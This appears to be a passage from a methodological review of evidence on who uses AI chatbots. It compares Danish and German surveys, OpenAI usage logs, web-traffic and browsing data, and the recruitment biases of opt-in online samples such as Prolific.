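Better evidence comes from a trial by Dillon and colleagues, cited by Humlum and Vestergaard, that randomly offered workers Microsoft Copilot. The firm they worked for was one of the main influences on whether they used it. Employers very probably affect who uses chatbots, but the 36-point difference between workplaces that encourage use and other workplaces is more likely to overstate the effect than understate it.

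Humlum and Vestergaard also used the registers to follow users' pay until December 2024. After ChatGPT's release, users' earnings and hours did not change measurably compared with those of similar non-users, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. The slightly higher pay of users in these occupations at that time therefore reflects who took up chatbots, and using them contributed little or nothing to it.

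### The German survey of 2024

The German evidence comes from DiWaBe 2.0, a 2024 survey linked to administrative records on workers and workplaces. *Employees Use AI*, from the Mannheim economic research institute ZEW, describes it as a representative sample of about 9,800 employees who pay into social insurance, which excludes civil servants and most self-employed people. Unlike the Danish survey, DiWaBe 2.0 spans the whole economy, so it can show whether exposure scores predict which occupations use AI.

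Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Exposure*, found that exposure alone accounts for only 14 percent of the differences in AI use between occupations. Like Bick and colleagues, they argue that use depends on what AI costs as well as on what it can do, and they add the cost of the person who would otherwise do the task. Suppose that using a chatbot for a report, including the time spent checking it, costs 10 euros. It is worth using if a lawyer would otherwise spend 60 euros' worth of time on the report, but not if a clerk would spend 8 euros' worth, even though the exposure score could be the same in both cases.

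The researchers' own index, which includes these costs, accounts for almost 60 percent of the differences. But they inferred the cost of using AI for each task from where workers were already using it, so their index should fit observed adoption better than a score made without that data. Predicting use in later years or in another country would be a fairer test.

The best exposure scores did better in the United States, explaining about half of the differences in AI use between occupations in 2025–26. The surveys differ in date and country, and possibly in what workers counted as AI. One plausible reason for the gap is that exposure matters more once workers are free to use the tools. *From Exposure to Adoption* found that use rises more steeply with exposure among workers who have more influence over how their organisation is run, and in countries with more workplace training.

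ZEW notes that employees in Germany also use AI that their employers have not formally introduced. Friedrich and Kagerl (2026) report in *Künstliche Intelligenz in deutschen Betrieben* that one in four German workplaces used generative AI by 2026, and about half of those had or planned rules on its use. In the rest, workers presumably decide for themselves, and the Danish results suggest that this leaves larger gaps in use between men and women and between young and old.

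### The case of financial advisers

Financial advisers had the lowest rate of use in the 2023–24 Danish survey but are among the heaviest users in the 2025–26 American survey. The table shows both measures.

| | Denmark | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | November 2023 – January 2024 | August 2025 – May 2026 |
| Question | Ever used ChatGPT for work | Uses generative AI for the job |
| Sample | Drawn from registers | Opt-in online panel |
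| Rate | 12% | 80% |

The Danish study also reports a rate of 34 percent for financial advisers, but that covers ChatGPT use for any purpose, so only the 12 percent is comparable. The American question covers more tools, though this mattered little while ChatGPT dominated the market. The Danish question includes people who tried ChatGPT once and stopped, which should raise the Danish rate, so the gap would probably be wider if the wording matched. The jobs seem similar, since the Danish questionnaire asked advisers about analysing clients' finances to meet their goals. The American figure may rest on very few people, but even the bottom of its margin of error, about 62 percent, is five times the Danish rate.

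General growth in AI use over two years can explain part of the difference. Gallup's measure of AI use at work among all American workers was about 2.3 times as high in 2025–26 as in 2023. If Danish advisers' use had grown at the same pace, it would have reached about 27 percent.

Differences between countries probably explain less. Denmark had the EU's highest rate of generative AI use in 2025, and Humlum and Vestergaard describe Danish workers' take-up as comparable to Americans'. A general reluctance among Danes would also not explain why Danish marketing professionals were five times as likely as Danish financial advisers to use ChatGPT for work. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) did find much more AI use in the United States than in Europe, and they attributed an important part of the difference to the mix of workers and firms.

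Employer rules are the explanation that best fits the Danish figures. On average, the advisers thought ChatGPT could halve the time for 47 percent of their tasks, the highest share in any of the 11 occupations. But 82 percent of the advisers who expected large savings reported an obstacle to using it, compared with 35 percent of software developers with the same expectation. Restrictions on sensitive data were a common obstacle. In the later survey, use was roughly 15 percent under a ban, about a third of the usual rate, and 93 percent in workplaces with encouragement, training and a company chatbot. That range is wide enough to cover the whole difference in use between the two countries' advisers.

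Employers' rules were also changing quickly. Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, launched its own chatbot, DanskeGPT, in March 2024, two months after the first survey ended, although some advisers still faced bans that December. Much of what changed over those two years was what employers allowed, so it is hard to separate the effect of the date from the effect of employers' rules. The American survey's occupation figures do not include employers' policies, so it remains unproven that permissive firms explain the 80 percent. Researchers studying financial advisers should ask them what their employers permit, since an adviser under a ban and one with a company chatbot may differ more than advisers in two countries do.

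## Company records and web traffic: who sends the messages

Surveys depend on what people remember and choose to report. Chatbot companies keep records of accounts and messages, called usage logs, which include people who would never answer a questionnaire. But the companies know much less about their users than a pollster would, since an account may hold little more than an email address, a name and an age.

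In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) studied the logs of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and employs most of the researchers. By July 2025, about 700 million accounts were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week. The number of people is somewhat lower because some have more than one account.

The researchers sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. A language model classified each message by topic and by whether it was part of someone's job, so no researcher read the messages. The sample excludes people who gave their age as under 18, had refused to let OpenAI train its models on their messages, or used ChatGPT without logging in. It also excludes business, enterprise and education accounts.

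### How the study learned about users

The researchers took age from what some users reported when they registered. To estimate gender, they looked up the first names of about 1.1 million users in lists that show whether a name usually belongs to men or women, and set aside names that were ambiguous or missing. An outside vendor collected publicly available information on the jobs and degrees of about 130,000 users.

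The researchers analysed the vendor's records without seeing them, using a "data clean room", a system that runs approved calculations and returns only totals for groups of at least 100 people. If 99 users were anaesthesiologists, the results would count them under a broader heading, such as medical professionals. The rule protects privacy but limits the study to comparing broad groups of occupations, whereas the Real-Time Population Survey compares hundreds of separate ones.

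| Trait | Source | Who is missing | What the main figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Users' own statements | Users who gave no age | Messages |
| Gender | First names | Users with ambiguous or unlisted names | Weekly active users |
| Education and occupation | Public information on about 130,000 users | Users the vendor could not match | Work-related share of each group's messages |

### Men and women

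OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that about 80 percent of weekly users with classifiable names had typically masculine ones in the first few months after ChatGPT's release. The share fell to 63 percent by January 2024 and 48 percent by June 2025. These figures count users, so they describe the user profile directly. They fit Pew's finding that women were about half of American chatbot users in February 2026, although OpenAI's data cover the whole world.

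The gender balance varies widely between countries. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) lists Brazil, Colombia and Poland among the countries where users with typically feminine names most outnumber those with masculine names, and Pakistan, Bangladesh and Mali among those where masculine names dominate most. It omits countries where at least half of users have names OpenAI could not classify. In the data files it now publishes as Signals, OpenAI classifies a name only if more than 95 percent of people with that name are of one gender. This strict rule makes each classification more reliable but excludes more users, probably more so in countries where many names are used by both sexes.

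Women's share of messages also rose, from 50.0 percent in June 2025 to 53.5 percent in March 2026, according to Thrive Agency (2026), a marketing firm that has compiled the Signals figures. This seems to conflict with Pew's survey, in which more American men than women use chatbots daily. Differences between countries could explain it. So could the logs' exclusion of business accounts, OpenAI's programming tool Codex and rival chatbots, if more men than women use these.

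### Work messages by education and occupation

Among the study's 130,000 matched users, those with more education devoted a larger share of their messages to work, according to results quoted in *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), a post on the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics.

| Group | Share of messages related to work |
|---|---|
| Less than a bachelor's degree | 37% |
| Bachelor's degree | 46% |
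| Some graduate education | 48% |
| Computer-related occupations | 57% |
| Management and business | 50% |
| Engineering and science | 48% |
| Other professional occupations | 44% |
| Non-professional occupations | 40% |

The differences by education shrink by about half when the researchers adjust for age, gender and other traits. Those between occupations change only slightly.

Every percentage in the table is higher than the average for ChatGPT users. In the main sample, about a third of messages (366,000 of 1.1 million) concerned work. People whose jobs and degrees a vendor can find in public sources probably use ChatGPT for work more than other users do. Chatterji and colleagues warn that the matched users may not be representative, and the comparison suggests that the table's percentages are too high for users in general. The ranking of the groups may still be right.

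These figures describe what each group's messages are about, not how many people in the group use ChatGPT. If one receptionist in ten used it, always for work, and every lawyer used it, half the time for work, the work share would be 100 percent for receptionists and only 50 percent for lawyers. The logs therefore support the survey finding that educated professionals use chatbots more for work, but adoption rates have to come from the surveys.

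Occupation also affects what people ask for. In computer-related jobs, 47 percent of work messages were requests for information or advice, compared with 32 percent in non-professional jobs, where people more often wanted ChatGPT to produce something. Technical help made up 37 percent of work messages in computer-related jobs, 16 percent in engineering and science and about 8 percent elsewhere. Writing made up about half of work messages in management, education, health care and non-professional jobs.

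Work messages more than tripled between June 2024 and June 2025, from 213 million to 716 million a day. Private messages grew faster, so the share of messages that were for work fell from 47 percent to 27 percent. The increase in work messages is consistent with surveys that found rising use at work over the same year.

A more recent OpenAI study, *Work at the Frontier*, instead takes occupations from the roles people enter when they sign up for a ChatGPT Business account, and drops anyone who enters none. It covers people whom the main study excluded, but only those whose employers pay for ChatGPT.

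### Under-26s and their share of messages

The study's best-known figure on age is that adults under 26 sent nearly half of all adult messages (46 percent, counting only users who had stated their age). The figure is a share of messages, so it does not mean that nearly half of ChatGPT's users are under 26.

A group's share of users can differ a great deal from its share of messages. Suppose three of every ten users are under 26 and send 20 messages a week each, while the other seven send 8 each. The young users then send 60 messages and the others 56, so three tenths of the users send more than half of the messages.

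Researchers who have message data can reduce this problem by taking a similar number of messages from each person. Chatterji and colleagues drew two samples from their matched users, one that counted heavy users in proportion to the number of messages they sent and another that included at most six messages from each user.

Newer data are still counts of messages. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October 2026, covers messages up to September 2026 and gives shares by age only for users who have stated their age. Thrive Agency lists the monthly figures up to March 2026, and some of them appear in the next table.

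| Age | April 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 36.1% | 31.2% | 33.3% | 30.3% |
| 25–34 | 36.7% | 38.1% | 35.9% | 35.8% |
| 35–44 | 15.8% | 17.3% | 17.1% | 18.6% |
| 45–54 | 7.0% | 8.0% | 8.2% | 9.1% |
| 55–64 | 2.6% | 3.2% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| 65+ | 1.9% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.4% |

The 36.1 percent for April 2025 is well below the study's 46 percent, partly because the age bands differ. Adding 25-year-olds to the Signals band would probably raise its figure to about 40 percent. Much of the remaining difference may be because the study goes back to May 2024 and young users' share has been falling.

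The youngest group's share also follows the school year, dropping in summer and recovering in autumn. Thrive Agency notes the same pattern in messages about schoolwork. Comparing August with the following November would therefore suggest that ChatGPT's users were getting younger, although they got older over the whole year.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that people aged 35 and over sent 27 percent of ChatGPT messages in April 2025 and 34 percent in March 2026, though people under 35 still sent most messages. In August, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) put the older group's gain over a year at "5%", which must mean percentage points to fit the monthly figures. In France and Czechia the gain was more than 10 points. Pew's surveys also show a shift toward older ChatGPT users in the United States.

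### Why the age figures clash with surveys

If people under 30 sent half of the messages from the 25-to-34 age group, they sent about 48 percent of ChatGPT messages in March 2026. A month earlier, they made up an estimated 28 percent of American ChatGPT users, based on Pew's survey.

One possible cause is that young people send more messages each. For 28 percent of users to send 48 percent of messages, the average user under 30 would have to send about 2.4 times as many as the average older user. Pew's survey provides little evidence of this, because chatbot users under 30 are less likely than those in their thirties and forties to use one daily. Young users could still send more messages on the days they use a chatbot, for example in long tutoring sessions, and tutoring and teaching account for about a tenth of all ChatGPT messages. OpenAI also found that users sent 50 percent more messages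 a day six months after signing up. This gives extra weight in message counts to early adopters, who in the United States were younger than today's users.

The worldwide user base can explain more, because many countries have younger populations than the United States and their chatbot users are younger still. In India, people under 30 send 80 percent of ChatGPT messages and those aged 18 to 24 send nearly half, according to *OpenAI says 18 to 24-year-olds account for nearly 50% of ChatGPT usage* (Mehta, 2026). The United States supplies about 17 percent of visits to ChatGPT's website, according to Thrive Agency. If it also sends 17 percent of messages, and under-30s send 28 percent of those, then under-30s elsewhere need to send only about 52 percent for the world figure to reach 48, and young Americans would not have to send more messages each than older ones.

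A third cause is that only some users state their age. The blog post on the study raises the possibility that younger users are more likely to do so, and the published figures don't rule it out. Suppose under-30s send 38 percent of messages, and 60 percent of their messages come from accounts with a stated age, compared with 40 percent of older people's. The published share for under-30s would then be 48 percent. Some teenagers may also give a false age to get past the limit of 18, and they would probably be counted in the youngest adult band.

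The missing business accounts probably matter less. Thrive Agency counts about 9 million paying business users and 900 million weekly users. Even if each business user sent ten times as many messages as everyone else, business users would send less than a tenth of all messages.

The worldwide user base is probably the largest of these causes, because the Indian figures are so extreme and young American users are no more likely than older ones to be daily users. Nobody has measured the effect of unstated ages. OpenAI now publishes age data by country, so researchers can compare its American data directly with American surveys. That would remove the effect of the worldwide user base and leave only the other two causes to separate. A study of American users that set a quota of 46 percent for people under 26 would recruit far too many of them.

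### Comparing chat records with survey answers

Researchers can also check surveys of workers against company records. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with records from three companies, using 332 work activities from the O\*NET database. The ChatGPT figures come from OpenAI's Signals data, the Claude figures from the March 2025 release of Anthropic's Economic Index, and the Copilot figures from Tomlinson and colleagues' 2025 study of Microsoft's chatbot. Bick and colleagues left out a similar study of Google's Gemini, whose figures for individual tasks are not public.

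For each source, the researchers calculated what share of all AI use at work went to each task. The table shows how well the sources agree. An ordinary correlation compares the shares, and a rank correlation compares only the order of the tasks. Both are 1 when the sources agree perfectly and near 0 when they are unrelated.

| Comparison | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Survey and ChatGPT | 0.11 | 0.40 |
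| Survey and Claude | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Survey and Copilot | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| ChatGPT and Claude | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| ChatGPT and Copilot | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Claude and Copilot | 0.08 | 0.62 |

In the first column, the companies' records barely agree with the survey or with one another, so the mismatch between the survey and the logs does not by itself show that either is faulty. The second column is more encouraging because the sources agree moderately on which tasks people use AI for most, though they disagree sharply on how much use those tasks receive.

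A few tasks account for most of the disagreement between the survey and the company records. One task accounts for half of the total squared difference for ChatGPT, and for over 60 percent for Claude and Copilot. The ten largest tasks make up 53 percent of use in ChatGPT's records, 46 percent in Claude's and 61 percent in Copilot's, but only 22 percent in the survey.

Bick and colleagues attribute much of this to how the companies sort chats into tasks. O\*NET describes tasks by their purpose in a particular job, but a company usually sees the text of a chat without knowing the user's job. If an economics professor asks a chatbot to analyse data for a research project, the right O\*NET task is researching a topic in the professor's field. A program that has only the text of the chat will probably assign it to a general task such as analysing data to identify trends, which O\*NET does not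 list for economics professors. More than 15 percent of ChatGPT messages are classified as editing written materials, although only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that task.

The companies also count differently. OpenAI classifies single messages, using the ten before each as context, while Anthropic and Microsoft classify whole conversations, and Microsoft can divide one conversation among several tasks. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2 percent of ChatGPT messages concern programming, compared with 33 percent of work-related Claude conversations in Anthropic's data. They attribute the gap partly to differences between the companies' users and partly to Anthropic's decision to count only conversations that might involve a job.

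The logs will include some minor uses that the survey misses because of its ten-task limit. But the survey records each worker's occupation, so it is the better guide to which jobs use AI. Several economists have instead estimated AI use by occupation from chat records, and Bick and colleagues think those estimates are likely to be inaccurate.

### What a share of chats means

Even with perfect sorting, a task's share of chats would not show how many workers use AI for it. In Bick and colleagues' formula, three quantities determine the share:

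a task's share of chats = (its share of all work × its adoption rate × chats per use) ÷ the same product added up over all tasks

A hypothetical example shows how the amount of work, the adoption rate and the number of chats per use affect the number of chats in the records. Suppose writing emails is 6 percent of all work, 20 percent of the people who do it use AI, and each use takes one chat. Suppose fixing software is 1 percent of all work, 60 percent of the people who do it use AI, and each use takes four chats. Multiplying the three numbers gives 1.2 for emails and 2.4 for software, so the records would contain twice as many chats about software as about emails. The adoption rate, however, would be three times as high for software, and people would use AI for it on half as many occasions.

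To calculate adoption rates from the chats, researchers would also need to know how common each task is and how many chats each use involves. They can estimate the first from O\*NET and official employment figures. The second is harder to estimate because the records do not mark where one piece of work ends and the next begins.

The formula also shows why logs cannot reveal non-users. Shares of chats always add up to 100 percent, whether a tenth of workers use chatbots or nine tenths do. If teachers send 5 percent of the messages, this could mean that most teachers use ChatGPT a little or that a few use it constantly. Logs also cannot show why people stay away. Surveys can ask, and they found bans at Danish employers and distrust among American adults.

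If the company knows a trait for nearly all its users, and official statistics give the size of each group, it can calculate messages per person for each group. OpenAI ranks countries this way. But a high rank does not show whether many people use ChatGPT or a few use it heavily. The company usually cannot make this calculation for occupations because it does not know its users' jobs.

According to Bick and colleagues, a forecaster can use chat logs to estimate the productivity gain to the economy if each use takes the same number of chats. The forecaster multiplies each task's share of chats by the gain on that task, adds up the results, and multiplies the total by the overall adoption rate, which has to come from outside the logs.

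### Web traffic

Web traffic data cover several companies at once and let researchers count visitors rather than messages. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, published in June 2026 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, uses estimates from the analytics company Similarweb. For each country, the researchers counted the people who visited the ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini websites each month, including each person only once, and divided the total by the country's population. They left out other chatbots because almost everyone in these data who visits another one also visits one of the three.

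The average share across countries in the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, rose from about 18 percent of the population in January 2025 to 28 percent in January 2026. Singapore had the highest share and the largest gain, from 36 to 63 percent, and the shares in Japan and Turkey more than doubled.

The average rose by a little over half, which is between the growth rates that official surveys found in Finland and Latvia from 2025 to 2026. The rise that surveys found is therefore unlikely to come mainly from people becoming more willing to admit they use AI.

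The levels are harder to compare. The OECD measure divides by the whole population, including small children. If a fifth of the population were children who never visited, 28 percent of the whole population would equal 35 percent of everyone else. The measure also misses chatbots inside other software. Similarweb estimates its figures from its own panel, which can introduce other errors, particularly in small countries.

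### Browsing histories

Browsing histories show how often particular people visit chatbots, so researchers can use them to check survey answers directly. *Most people rarely use AI* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study by McKinley and colleagues in which 499 students at two universities and 455 members of the general public shared up to 90 days of web history. AI sites accounted for 1 percent of the students' visits and 0.44 percent of the public's. Among the students, a small number of people made most of the AI visits.

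The percentages are small because people visit so many web pages. The study covered more than 14 million visits, or about 15,000 per person. If the two groups browsed about equally, 0.44 percent is around 65 visits to AI sites per person, or about five a week. A few heavy users may have raised this average, but it is compatible with surveys in which large shares of adults use chatbots, most of them lightly. A single visit can also contain a long conversation.

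The study included only Chrome users and did not record mobile app use, so it probably undercounts AI use, especially among people who mostly use a phone. Age was not related to AI use among the students, but students are mostly of similar ages, so this is weak evidence about adults in general.

In the public sample, people's estimates of how often they used AI matched their browsing records only moderately well. Some of the mismatch may come from phone use that the records missed. Still, a survey question about frequency will misclassify some light users as heavy and some heavy users as light. Researchers who need to tell the two apart could ask participants to share their browsing records, although people who agree to share three months of history may be unusual.

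## Who is recruited into studies of AI users

Researchers who study AI users usually recruit a few hundred people online rather than using national surveys or company logs. They ask these people questions or give them a task, and report the results as findings about users. Three studies from 2026 worked this way. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* examines how well Americans recognise the ways generative AI can fail. Zhang and Lee (2026), in *The Comparative Trap*, examined whether Chinese users who habitually compare themselves with others are more likely to lose control of their AI use. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, asked users, AI developers and policymakers what they want to know about AI systems.

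| Study | Fieldwork | Participants | How the researchers found them | Make-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* | August – September 2025 | 960 US adults | Prolific, with quotas for age, sex and ethnicity | 93% use generative AI |
| Zhang and Lee | Not given | 396 Chinese users | Anonymous questionnaire, channel not named | 97% aged 19–35, 86% with a bachelor's degree or higher |
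| Smith and colleagues | October 2025 – April 2026 | 400 people in 27 countries | 290 through Prolific, 110 through the researchers' contacts | 47% aged 25–34, 59% use generative AI daily |

### An invitation that mentions AI

The American study had a broad age spread because it used Prolific's option for a representative sample, which fills quotas until the participants match US adults in age, sex and ethnicity. But 897 of the 960 participants used at least one generative AI tool, and 85 percent used ChatGPT. Pew's figure for ChatGPT use among US adults was 34 percent in early 2025 and 44 percent a year later.

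The researchers suggest two reasons. Their study was listed on Prolific as "Generative AI Perceptions and Attitudes", so people uninterested in AI could easily skip it. Prolific's members also tend to know more about technology than other people. The researchers had left failures and harms out of the invitation, but this was to guard against a different bias, attracting people with bad experiences of AI. Since every participant saw the same title, the study cannot show how much each reason contributed. The platform probably accounts for a good deal, because 93 percent of Enock and Margetts' British sample from Prolific had also used a chatbot.

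The age quotas did not solve this problem, and in one respect they made it harder to see. If the sample matched the population by age, about 450 participants were 50 or over. Only 63 participants of any age did not use generative AI, so at least 86 percent of those 50 or over must have used it. Pew's 2026 figures imply that about a third of Americans in that age group use a chatbot. Generative AI is a slightly wider category than chatbots, but that cannot explain such a large gap. The older participants are therefore much less typical of their age group than the younger ones, and any comparison of young and old participants will understate the real difference between the age groups.

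The quotas also make the sample too old to represent users. If the researchers dropped the 63 non-users, at least 43 percent of the remaining participants would be 50 or over, compared with about 32 percent of American chatbot users.

The small number of non-users affects the study's findings. Participants often mentioned errors visible in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but rarely mentioned failures by the developer, such as collecting training data without permission. Non-users mentioned unauthorized data collection more often than users did, and most had a negative opinion of AI's abilities and effects. They make up 6.5 percent of the sample but about half of American adults, so the public is probably more aware of the data collection problem than the sample suggests.

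The group looks unusually confident, even for a sample of users. Fifty-seven percent of the users called themselves proficient, which the questionnaire defined as using AI in advanced and efficient ways for complex tasks. In the Epoch AI and Ipsos poll of March 2026, most weekly users had done only one or two quick tasks on their busiest day.

The sample is better suited to testing the questionnaire, which was the researchers' main purpose. They randomly assigned each participant to one of 48 versions of a scenario, with about 20 people per version, so differences between versions do not depend on who joined the study. They call the 960 participants a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach, and advise using a probability-based or weighted national sample to draw conclusions about the public.

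### Testing the claim that young, educated samples are representative

Zhang and Lee paid Chinese respondents 3 yuan, about 40 US cents, for each completed questionnaire. They collected 526 and kept 396 after removing careless answers and people who had never used generative AI. They do not say where they distributed the questionnaire, although a link in a student chat group would reach very different people from a link on a general survey site.

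The result looks like a sample of students and recent graduates. Forty-two percent were aged 19 to 23, another 34 percent were 24 to 27, and only 12 people were 36 or older. Zhang and Lee argue that their sample is "highly representative" because the core users of generative AI are mainly young and well educated. For the claim about core users, they cite a 2024 OECD paper on which workers AI will affect most, and China is not an OECD member.

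The China Internet Network Information Center, which surveys internet use, counted 515 million generative AI users in China in June 2025, or 36.5 percent of the population (Newsgd, *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln*). China Daily (2025) reports the age and education of these users.

| | All Chinese users, June 2025 | Zhang and Lee's sample |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 40 or over | 25.4% | At most 3% |
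| College, bachelor's or higher degree | 37.5% | At least 86% |

The Chinese report also describes young and middle-aged people with more education as the core user group, yet it found that more than 60 percent of users had no degree. Both can be true because people with more education are more likely to be users but make up a small share of the population. About 15 percent of China's population had at least a college education in the 2020 census, and the share has risen since. Graduates were therefore roughly twice as common among users as in the population, but still a minority of users.

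The sample differs from the user population more than either row of the table shows, because most of its members are both young and educated. Graduates under 40 make up at least 83 percent of the sample but at most 37.5 percent of Chinese users, a limit that assumes every graduate among those users is under 40.

The official figure for graduates may be low because the users counted could include pupils too young to have a degree. Even if a fifth of all users were pupils, about 47 percent of the others would be graduates, still far below 86 percent. Some people in Zhang and Lee's "undergraduate" category may also still be studying, since many participants were under 24.

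The argument is getting weaker as more people use the technology. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reports that adoption had passed 50 percent by the end of June 2026. Any group's share of users in China can therefore be at most twice its share of the population, down from about 2.7 times a year earlier.

A skewed sample does less harm to Zhang and Lee's main aim, which was to measure how traits relate to one another. They found a correlation of 0.46 between a person's tendency to compare themselves with others and problematic AI use, meaning use the person struggles to control. This could hold for all Chinese users if the link were equally strong among young graduates and middle-aged shop workers. But Zhang and Lee attribute the link to competition, because people fear falling behind others who use AI better. Students and recent graduates looking for work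 may feel that pressure more than most, so the link could well be weaker in other groups. The study had twelve participants aged 36 or over, too few to check whether it is weaker among older users.

The averages are even less useful for describing the average Chinese user. Participants averaged 4.25 out of 7 on problematic use, but they were young, educated people who answered one questionnaire. The study supports the narrower conclusion that the two traits tend to go together among young, educated Chinese users.

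### A sample that mixes users with experts

Smith and colleagues wanted to compare groups, so they recruited 250 end-users, 94 people who build AI products and 56 who work on AI policy. Any figure for all 400 depends on the mix of groups. For example, 28 percent of end-users said that companies' current transparency practices reflect their needs very well, compared with 53 percent of builders and 49 percent of policymakers. The figure for the whole sample is about 37 percent, but it would be wrong to report that as the view of AI users.

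The end-users are not typical either, because they had to use generative AI in their "primary role", presumably a job or studies. This requirement excludes people who use chatbots only in private life, who make up nearly half of working-age American users.

The researchers also set recruitment goals for different regions to get international participation, but all participants had to speak English, and most came through Prolific. In the resulting sample, 36 percent lived in the United States and 32 percent in South Africa, while only nine people lived in India. Twelve participants lived in countries that the World Bank classes below upper-middle income, and Smith and colleagues call their result for this group speculative.

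Participants also had unusual technical skills. About 72 percent could at least read computer code. Even if all 94 builders could, so could 192 of the other 306 participants (63 percent). The study's main finding was that only 29 percent of end-users knew of or had used system cards, the documents in which companies describe an AI system and its risks, compared with 73 percent of builders. The share is probably even lower among ordinary users, most of whom cannot read code.

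The sample's age profile is harder to judge, because nobody has published the ages of chatbot users for the study's mix of 27 countries. Forty-seven percent of participants were aged 25 to 34 and 18 percent were younger, so about 65 percent were under 35. Worldwide, people under 35 sent a similar share of ChatGPT messages in March 2026, 66 percent, but that figure counts messages rather than users. The match is also partly accidental, because people aged 18 to 24 sent 30 percent of messages but are only 18 percent of the sample. Pew's figures imply that about 37 percent of American chatbot users are under 35. The share across the 27 countries could be higher, because some of them have much younger populations.

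The study's strongest result is the 25-point gap between end-users and builders, which is too large to be chance with 250 and 94 people. Still, the groups may differ in more than their roles. Smith and colleagues recruited end-users mainly through Prolific and policymakers mainly through their own contacts. For builders, the methods section lists Prolific as the main route, while an appendix lists the researchers' contacts. People who know researchers working on AI transparency are probably better informed about it than other builders, so part of the gap could come from recruitment.

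### Asking two samples the same questions

The best way to measure the effect of recruitment is to ask the same questions of samples recruited in different ways. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) did this in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, for the Sentience Institute, which studies how people regard AI systems. In November and December 2024 they surveyed 1,099 American adults through Ipsos, which matched the sample to the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. They also surveyed 1,510 through Prolific, using its "Representative Sample" option.

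The two samples had nearly the same ages and balance of men and women, but differed in many other ways. The figures below are unweighted except for those in the last row.

| | Ipsos | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 55 or over | 39% | 37% |
| Women | 51% | 50% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 39% | 51% |
| Not religious | 22% | 36% |
| Works with AI | 19% | 31% |
| Has had a conversation with an AI or robot | 29% | 64% |
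| No experience with AI or robots of any kind listed | 48% | 16% |
| Believes that sentient AI already exists | 17% | 11% |
| Supports a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |

Prolific participants were also more liberal and reported much lower incomes. Only 6 percent had an income of $100,000 or more, compared with 47 percent in the Ipsos sample. That gap is surprisingly large given that the Prolific participants were more educated, and some people may have reported their own income and others their household's.

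"Nationally representative" is a generous description of the Ipsos sample, which came from opt-in panels such as Dynata and Ipsos's own iSay. Prolific's sample is also opt-in, so the difference between the two does not by itself show which is closer to the truth. For AI use, they can be checked against Pew's figures for ChatGPT, which were 23 percent in early 2024 and 34 percent in early 2025. The 29 percent in the Ipsos sample falls between these. The questions differ, since talking to an AI or a robot covers more than ChatGPT, but the Prolific figure of 64 percent is far above both Pew figures.

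After weighting, the samples still differed significantly on 82 percent of the survey's questions. Prolific participants had more contact with AI, but they showed less moral concern for it and saw it as less of a threat. Within the survey, contact with AI was associated with greater moral concern, so knowing that a sample contains too many AI users is not enough to predict the direction of the error.

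Pauketat and colleagues then tested whether the samples' different make-up explained the gaps in attitudes. They split each gap into a part due to measured traits, such as age, sex, income, politics and contact with AI, and a part that remains when those traits are equal. Measured traits explained only 4.3 percent of the gap in moral concern. Based on those traits alone, Prolific participants should have attributed more of a mind to AI than the Ipsos sample did, but they attributed less, so adjusting for the traits would widen that gap.

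The comparison is weaker because Pauketat and colleagues, following each company's own quotas, weighted the Ipsos sample on six traits but the Prolific sample only on age, sex and ethnicity. Weighting the Prolific answers on education as well might have removed some of the differences, but measured traits explain only a small share of them, so most would probably remain.

*Digital Technologies and Sampling* (2025), from the social science research institute GESIS, describes a similar comparison in Germany, this time with a probability sample. In 2023, GESIS recruited 1,768 people through Facebook and Instagram advertisements for a panel whose members answer surveys and can share data on their online behaviour. It recruited another 800 from past participants in ALLBUS, a long-running German survey with a random sample.

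To compare the two groups, GESIS calculated the average relative difference between their answers. For each possible answer, the calculation is:

relative difference = (share in the Meta sample − share in the ALLBUS sample) ÷ share in the ALLBUS sample

GESIS averaged the absolute differences. The average was 37 percent for ChatGPT use, with the largest difference in regular use, which was twice as common in the Meta sample. It was 15 percent for four statements about AI, including that it helps with work and that companies can easily misuse it.

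The measure exaggerates differences between samples when few people give an answer. If 4 percent of one sample and 8 percent of the other used ChatGPT regularly, the relative difference would be 100 percent, although the shares differ by only 4 percentage points. Regular use was uncommon in 2023, so this probably explains part of the 37 percent.

In both countries, recruitment nevertheless distorted figures on AI use much more than figures on opinions. In the American comparison, the share who had talked with an AI differed by about 120 percent between the Prolific and Ipsos samples by GESIS's measure, while support for a ban on sentient AI differed by about 14 percent. A 9-point error in support for a ban could still mislead a policymaker.

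The difference between Meta users and the German public is probably larger than GESIS measured. ALLBUS first interviewed a random sample, but those participants then had to agree to join a panel about digital behaviour, and people who rarely go online had little reason to. GESIS also reports that just under 48 percent of the two samples combined had tried ChatGPT. About 69 percent of the combined group came through Meta, so the figure is too high for Germany as a whole.

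### People who leave when asked to use AI

Selection continues after people join a study, because some drop out. *Opting Out of Generative AI* (Ulloa, Kulshrestha and Kacperski, 2025) grew out of a September 2023 experiment on online search and political opinions. The researchers had recruited 1,636 people in Germany, aged 25 to 64, from the online panel of the company Bilendi. When Bilendi warned them that participants were abandoning one of the tasks, they studied the dropouts separately.

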